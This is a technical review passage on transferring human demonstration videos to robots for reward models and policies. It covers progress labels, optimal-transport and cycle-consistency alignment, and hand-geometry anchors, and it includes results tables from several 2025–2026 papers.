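Newer models train on many tasks at once and take a written instruction along with the video. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses 24 sources of robot, human and simulated video, with later frames labelled as higher progress. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, use a similar label for successful demonstrations. At frame t of a video with T frames, the target is

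progress = t/T

Robometer processes all the videos with a pretrained vision-language model and has no loss that matches the features of different bodies. The shared progress labels encourage similar outputs. Unlike cycle-consistency, these labels specify the direction of progress, because the final frame of a successful video always has a target of 1.

Elapsed time still needs correction because recordings often continue after the task is finished, sometimes while the robot returns to its starting position. Liang and colleagues therefore watched ten videos from each data source to estimate when the task ended. The end points they list range from 70 per cent of the recording in one robot dataset to 100 per cent in others. Without a correction, the same finished state could have a progress target of 0.7 for one robot and 1 for another.

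The model also learns from comparisons between better and worse videos. Some pairs contain real successes and failures, while others contain videos of different tasks or an expert video partly played backwards. Progress targets fall during the reversed part, so the model learns that a robot can undo its work. These comparisons let the researchers use failed videos without grading every frame.

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on videos from three institutions, with new scenes and camera positions. They report 976 videos covering six bodies, three of them absent from training, in the main text, but an appendix table lists 571 videos from five robots. The following results show the effect of adding comparisons.

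| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Kendall's tau for ranking outcomes | Average reward for success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons, no failed videos | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Comparisons and failed videos | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Correlation with time hardly changed, but the ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts improved greatly. A reward function that ignored the image and output t/T, the fraction of the video elapsed, would score a perfect 1 for correlation with time. Its other two scores would be zero because it would give every attempt a final reward of 1. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of benchmarks that contain only successful videos with steady progress, and recommend adding failures, reversals, pauses and recoveries.

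The results are encouraging for transfer, but because they combine changes of body, scene and camera, they cannot show how much changing the body alone reduces accuracy. Liang and colleagues tested usefulness more directly by training policies for an SO-101 arm, which was absent from Robometer's training data. They used a fixed mixture of expert and poor demonstrations on that arm. Across two tasks, Robometer's rewards produced an average of 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative. This shows that the reward can help a new robot, although the robot's own expert demonstrations also contributed.

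*RoboReward* (2026) describes a model that grades complete attempts from 1 to 5 instead of labelling frames by time. Its average error of 0.665 was the lowest of 22 models on the paper's own benchmark, but accuracy varied markedly across bodies, scenes and viewpoints. A model with a low average error can therefore still perform poorly on the body that an engineer wants to use. On Liang and colleagues' test, two versions of the model ranked outcomes with tau values of 0.47 and 0.50.

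Liang and colleagues found that training on EPIC-KITCHENS alone, a set of human videos recorded in kitchens, helped predict rewards for robots, while training on EgoDex, another set of human videos, did not. They suggest that EPIC-KITCHENS may have helped because its backgrounds are more varied and cluttered.

### Time as a proxy for progress

Temporal order is a proxy for class-conditional invariance, because time-based labels require outputs to match at the same fraction of each video, not at the same level of task progress. These requirements agree if both bodies move through the task on the same schedule. In the drawer timings, the schedules differ, so a model that predicts elapsed time exactly must output different values for the same drawer position.

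Cycle-consistency is more flexible because it can match the two half-shut drawers even though they appear at different fractions of their videos. If both bodies pass through each stage without pausing, an encoder with conditional invariance can have zero cycle loss. But a reversed encoder can too, so zero loss does not show that an encoder has conditional invariance.

Temporal methods can avoid the lower bound on joint error because they do not require equal feature distributions. However, the bound would still apply if the encoder kept only t/T, the fraction of the video that has elapsed. Frames sampled evenly from any complete video are spread evenly between t/T = 0 and t/T = 1, so the two bodies would have the same feature distribution.

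For the drawer, a predictor that uses elapsed time and matches the hand's progress exactly would output 0 for the first half of the video and then rise steadily to 1. Its mean absolute error on the gripper would be 0.125, the minimum under perfect marginal alignment. The predicted progress would rise from 0 to 0.8 while the gripper repositioned and the drawer stayed half shut. This might encourage a useful change of position, but it would do little to encourage finishing the task if the gripper could collect the reward without pushing the drawer again.

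## Human-to-robot experiments that align by action or behaviour

Most experiments with real human hands and real robots train policies, which choose actions, rather than rewards. The network learns by imitation to reproduce actions recorded while people do a task with their own hands and while they steer the robot remotely. If the robot then succeeds at a task demonstrated only with human hands, the encoder has probably given the right human and robot states similar features. That success doesn't show that a reward computed from those features would be safe to optimise, because the robot never searches for states in which the reward is too high.

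The recorded robot actions also make the problem easier than learning a reward for an unlabelled gripper. If the encoder confuses two robot states that need different actions, the policy makes errors on the robot's own demonstrations, and training can correct them. The most informative tests therefore use situations that appear only in the human data.

### Matching features and motions together

In *EgoBridge*, Punamiya, Patel and colleagues (2025) train one policy on demonstrations by people and by a two-armed robot. The people wear smart glasses that record their view and track their hands. The robot carries the same glasses at head height, which removes most of the difference between the cameras.

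They object that marginal alignment can discard information the policy needs to choose an action. It suits image classification, where a broad category is enough, but a robot needs finer detail. They therefore try to align the joint distribution of features and actions, so that the next few seconds of motion play the part that task progress plays in a reward. Each training step works as follows:

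1. Draw 32 human samples and 32 robot samples. Each contains an observation and the motion that followed it.
2. Compare every human motion with every robot motion by dynamic time warping, which lines up two sequences in order but lets either one wait for the other.
3. For each robot sample j, pick the human sample with the most similar motion.
4. Compute the squared distance between the features of every human-robot pair. Multiply it by a small constant c for the picked pairs, and leave it unchanged for the rest.
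5. Find the cheapest way to match the whole human batch to the whole robot batch, and update the encoder to lower the cost.

With C_ij for the cost from step 4 and T_ij for how much of human sample i the cheapest plan matches to robot sample j, the alignment loss is

L = Σ T_ij C_ij

A second loss trains the policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions.

Time warping matters because people can be two or three times as fast as a remotely operated robot. Suppose a hand is at 0, 5, 10 and 10 centimetres in four successive steps, and a gripper that starts moving one step later is at 0, 0, 5 and 10. Comparing the positions step by step gives a total squared difference of 50. Time warping pairs each position with an equal one, so the difference is 0.

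These experiments supplement feature matching with the tracked motion of the human and the robot in shared coordinates. This can rule out an alignment that matches opening a drawer with closing it, because pulling and pushing are opposite motions even if the images have similar features.

However, the plan in step 5 must give every sample equal weight. Suppose a batch has ten human frames and ten robot frames, and the drawer is shut in five of the human frames but only one of the robot frames. The plan must then match at least four of the shut-drawer human frames to open-drawer robot frames, whatever pairs step 3 picked. The loss can reach zero only if all matched frames have identical features, which would give the two batches the same overall feature distribution. The motion pairs influence which marginal alignment the encoder approaches, but if the encoder reaches that alignment, the lower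 bound for unequal proportions still applies. The imitation loss penalizes wrong mergers when the merged states need different actions.

### Results on drawers, coffee and laundry

Punamiya and colleagues tested three tasks on the real robot. In the drawer task, it had to put a toy into an open drawer in a 24-drawer array and close the drawer. In the coffee task, it had to scoop beans with a spoon and empty them into a container. In the laundry task, it had to fold a shirt with both arms.

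| Task | Robot demonstrations | Human data | Trials | Seen only in human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 144 | 1 hour | 48 | A quarter of the drawers |
| Coffee | 50 | 2 hours | 15 per condition | A coffee grinder as the container, and a new scene |
| Laundry | 300 | 2 hours | 18 | Nothing specified |

The baselines were a policy trained only on robot data, joint training without an alignment loss, and three earlier methods. EgoMimic masks the arms in the images, MimicPlay aligns the overall feature distributions of a high-level planner, and ATM predicts how points in the image will move. The results below are success rates.

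| Method | Coffee, familiar | Coffee, grinder | Coffee, grinder and new scene | Familiar drawers | New drawers | Laundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 33% | 40% | 7% | 19% | 0% | 28% |
| Joint training | 53% | 46% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 33% |
| EgoMimic | 60% | 53% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 33% |
| MimicPlay | 33% | 27% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 28% |
| ATM | 47% | 33% | 0% | 6% | 8% | 28% |
| EgoBridge | 67% | 60% | 27% | 47% | 33% | 72% |

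The paper's headline gain of 44 percentage points comes from laundry, where its success rate was 72 per cent, against 28 per cent for the weakest baselines. The gain over the best baselines was 39 points (13 successes in 18 trials against 6), which is the clearest of the three results.

The new drawers come closest here to testing unseen behaviour, because the robot had to reach places that only people had reached in the training data. It succeeded in 4 of 12 trials (33 per cent). The robot data contained no correct match for the human motions towards these drawers, but the plan still had to match them with something. Perfect alignment would have given those human frames the same features as robot frames from other parts of the array, so some of the robot's success presumably depended on the alignment remaining incomplete.

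Punamiya and colleagues also compared four versions of the loss on the drawer task, including plain marginal alignment with the same transport method.

| Alignment | Familiar drawers | New drawers |
|---|---|---|
| None (joint training) | 22% | 0% |
| Marginal | 33% | 17% |
| Pairs picked by step-by-step motion | 14% | 17% |
| Pairs picked by time warping | 47% | 33% |

They conclude that marginal alignment cannot transfer knowledge from human data effectively, but their results don't support a claim that strong. Marginal alignment did better than no alignment on both sets of drawers. Time-warped pairs did better still, with 17 successes to marginal alignment's 12 on the familiar drawers and 4 to 2 on the new ones, but chance could easily produce differences that small. Pairs picked without time warping gave the worst result on familiar drawers (given as 17 per cent in the paper's text instead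 of 14), which suggests that confident but wrong pairs can be worse than no pairs.

A simulated task with more trials gave the same ranking. A round pusher represented the human and a triangular one represented the robot, and each had to push a T-shaped block into place. Over 100 starting positions, the method outperformed both maximum mean discrepancy and marginal optimal transport when the background and the mirrored block had appeared only in the round pusher's data.

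### Why similar motion can mean different progress

Similar motion is a proxy for being at the same stage of a task, and Punamiya and colleagues doubt that it will be as informative when one model learns many tasks. The drawer example from earlier sections shows that it can also mislead within one task. After pushing the drawer half shut, the gripper backs off and lines up again. The nearest human motion is probably the hand's first approach, when the drawer is fully open. Giving these two frames the same features is harmless for a policy, since both bodies should move towards the drawer. But a reward based on those features would score a half-shut drawer the same as a fully open one.

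Failed attempts are another problem, because a gripper that slips off the drawer front can make the same movement as one that closes the drawer. The demonstrations contain few failed attempts, so a policy can learn from them without distinguishing failure from success, but a reward has to distinguish the two.

### Several counterparts, or none

*BATCH* (Liu and Song, 2026) matches human and robot frames by a learned measure of behaviour instead of by motion. It starts from temporal cycle-consistency, which averages all plausible matches for a frame. This works badly when a state recurs, as in the earlier example of putting a cup in a drawer, because the average of two matching human frames may resemble neither.

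Their encoder therefore keeps the matches apart. For each robot frame, it computes how similar every human frame is and approximates these similarities over time with several bell curves. Each curve produces its own average human frame, and a separate cycle runs from that frame back to the robot video. For robot frame i, the error is

ℓ_i = Σ π_k [ (i − μ_k)² + a log σ_k ]

where π_k is the weight of match k, μ_k is the time at which its cycle ends, σ_k is the spread around that time, and a is a constant.

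Some frames have no counterpart at all, such as those in which the gripper lines up for a second push. For these, the network predicts a relevance weight b between 0 and 1, and the loss becomes

L_i = b ℓ_i + (1 − b) / ℓ_i

If ℓ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 when b is 1 and 10 when b is 0. If ℓ is 4, the loss is 4 when b is 1 and 0.25 when b is 0. So training raises b for frames whose cycles return reliably and lowers it for the others. This formula alone would also give a low loss to an encoder that made every frame unmatchable, so the matches need a separate check.

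After training the encoder, Liu and Song use time warping on its features to find the stretch of human video that best fits each short stretch of robot video. Time warping moves forward through both videos, so an encoder that reversed progress would produce poor matches. The outside information is the order of events in successful human and robot demonstrations of the same task. Similar head-mounted cameras also help.

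They then compared the matches with labels for the phases of each task. This is closer to a test of class-conditional invariance than a policy's success rate, because it measures whether matched frames show the same phase. One task is putting an object in a container, a cycle of four phases that repeats six or seven times per recording. The other is placing a cup on a saucer, which has three phases. The table gives the share of matched frames in the same phase, for human videos from the robot's own setting and from new scenes.

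| Basis for matching | Container, same setting | Container, new scenes | Cup, same setting | Cup, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features | 69.0% | 57.8% | 64.8% | 71.7% |
| Learned features, no time warping | 61.8% | 24.7% | 61.9% | 70.8% |
| Learned features and hand position | 43.7% | 54.6% | 79.2% | 76.5% |
| Hand position only | 17.1% | 33.8% | 70.4% | 67.1% |
| Movement from the starting position only | 25.6% | 39.6% | 34.2% | 29.2% |
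| General image features (DINOv3) | 39.4% | 42.3% | 48.9% | 22.1% |
| Share of video elapsed | 34.9% | 25.5% | 32.5% | 60.4% |

With four equally long phases, random matching would be right about 25 per cent of the time. On the container task, the accuracy of matching by position or movement alone ranged from below 25 per cent to about 40 per cent. On the cup task, position worked well, probably because hands and grippers had to go to similar places. These results support the doubts about motion as a general proxy, but they don't directly test the earlier method, which ran on different tasks and picked its pairs from small batches.

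Even the learned features put 31 to 42 per cent of container frames in the wrong phase, but the errors were usually small. On a scale where a full cycle counts as 1 and each phase as 0.25, the average error was 0.061 in the same setting and 0.098 in new scenes, so many of the mismatches probably lay near the boundary between two phases. That may be good enough for a policy, but a reward is more sensitive because small errors matter most at the boundary between "nearly done" and "done".

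### What the matches add to a policy

Liu and Song used the matched videos to fine-tune a policy built on a large pretrained video model. They trained it on human and robot demonstrations jointly for half of the training steps, and to predict the robot's future video from the matching human clip for the other half. They had 90 robot demonstrations of the container task and 270 of the cup task, but only five or eight human demonstrations for each new situation.

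The tests used backgrounds and objects that appeared only in the human data, with 20 one-minute trials of the container task and 30 trials of the cup task. Averaged over both tasks, performance was 45 per cent higher in relative terms than with joint training alone and 138 per cent higher than with robot data alone.

Replacing the matched pairs with random ones lowered performance on both tasks. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of good matches over no matches, because with random pairs the model had to predict robot video from an unrelated human clip in half of the training steps. In another version, Liu and Song replaced the video prediction with an optimal-transport loss similar to the one in *EgoBridge*. This version beat joint training on the container task but only equalled it on the cup task.

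No test removes only the separate matches or only the relevance weight, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Liu and Song also expect problems when people and robots use different strategies or do the steps in different orders.

### Body parts and hand geometry as anchors

*LACE* trains the encoder to give similar features to corresponding labelled points on human and robot hands, such as the thumb tips. The robot's joint angles and the camera's position determine where the robot's points appear in the image, so nobody has to mark them manually. A second loss keeps the features of other objects close to those of the original network.

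Before this training, DINOv3, a widely used image encoder, was poor at matching hand parts across bodies, with an average error of 87 pixels between human and robot hands, compared with 35 between human hands and 23 between robot hands. Training on frames from one robot demonstration cut the cross-body error to 19 pixels. The researchers then trained a grasping policy without any robot demonstrations. It picked up the target object in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 1 of 20 with the original encoder. With a distracting object on the table, which only the human data had included, it succeeded 13 times, compared with 0 for the original encoder.

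Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs*, use hand geometry to align human and robot features. They add a layer to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and an instruction into robot actions. The layer's features must predict the wrist's position and rotation and the positions of five fingertips, for both human and robot frames. Each frame has its own target, so the method needs no matched human-robot pairs. A second component encodes human and robot actions in a shared form but uses a separate decoder for each body.

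The robot had picked up some kinds of object, and people demonstrated picking up other kinds. People also demonstrated opening and closing an air fryer, which the robot had never done. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit such as 30 points for reaching the object.

| Training | New objects (90 trials) | New skills (30 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Joint training | 8.0 | 0.0 |
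| Joint training, shared action format | 27.2 | 0.0 |
| With hand geometry | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| With hand geometry and shared action code | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| Full method | 51.8 | 62.7 |

The robot completed the whole task in only 12 per cent of trials with new objects and 30 per cent with new skills, so the scores include a lot of partial success. Hand geometry helped with objects but transferred no new skills until the researchers added the shared action code. The full method also pulls the average human and robot action codes together. This is a weak form of marginal alignment, and Park and colleagues note that it does not guarantee correct matches between individual samples.

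Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LIDEA*, make matched pairs of human and robot images by erasing the person from about 5 million frames and drawing a robot gripper in the equivalent pose. They then train an encoder to give both versions the same features. The rest of the scene is unchanged, so each pair shows the same state of the object. They report that human data could replace up to 80 per cent of robot demonstrations.

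Aligning body parts and hand geometry can remove differences in appearance between bodies, but progress has to be measured from features of the object, which these anchors don't align. A thumb is the same body part whether a drawer is open or shut, and a gripper can be in the right pose beside a drawer that hasn't moved.

### Shared features without an alignment loss

A model trained on enough robots, tasks and scenes might learn features that work for any body, which could make alignment losses unnecessary. Human videos would then be one more kind of training data. *LACE* cites *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2025 paper from the company Physical Intelligence, among works that observe shared features emerging from joint training. *LACE* adds that such methods need large and varied data, or demonstrations that line up in time.

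Punamiya and colleagues report the opposite for their joint training, which often left human and robot features in separate clusters. Their method brought the clusters together, and neighbouring features more often came from the same phase of the task. But they trained a separate policy for each task, on 50 to 300 robot demonstrations and one or two hours of human data. Separate clusters at that scale don't contradict a claim about broad pretraining.

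Transfer can also occur when features form separate clusters. In the coffee task, joint training without alignment raised success in the familiar setting from 33 to 53 per cent. In *LACE*, a policy trained without robot demonstrations located both hand and object in 16 per cent of test images with the original encoder and 75 per cent with the aligned one. After joint training on 200 human and 50 robot demonstrations, the figures were 93 and 94 per cent, but the robot still grasped the object in only 4 of 20 trials with the original encoder, compared with 13 of 20 with the aligned one.

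Pretraining needs more than scale to help with human-to-robot transfer. DINOv3 learned from an enormous collection of internet images but matched human and robot hands badly, probably because the collection contained few robots. The model that Park and colleagues started from had the opposite gap because it was pretrained mainly on robots. Joint training with human data then lowered its score on new objects. They kept its vision and language networks frozen during fine-tuning, which left little room for shared features to form.

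Park and colleagues' experiments with more data come closest to separating the effect of scale from that of alignment. They trained their model further on 14,548 human and robot recordings, then fine-tuned it on robot data to handle parcels. Over 50 trials, success was 64 per cent without the extra training, 72 per cent with it, and 78 per cent with the hand-geometry loss as well. More data helped and alignment helped further, but the gains were only four trials and three trials respectively. The parcel task also had robot demonstrations, so it did not test whether the robot could learn behaviour that only people had shown.

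In their separate tests of human-taught skills, the same extra training raised the full method's score from 62.7 to 81.7. This shows that scale and alignment can work together, but the researchers did not test a version with the extra data and without alignment. Data scale could therefore explain the disagreement between the two positions, but so could differences in network size, the mix of bodies in pretraining, or which layers the researchers trained.
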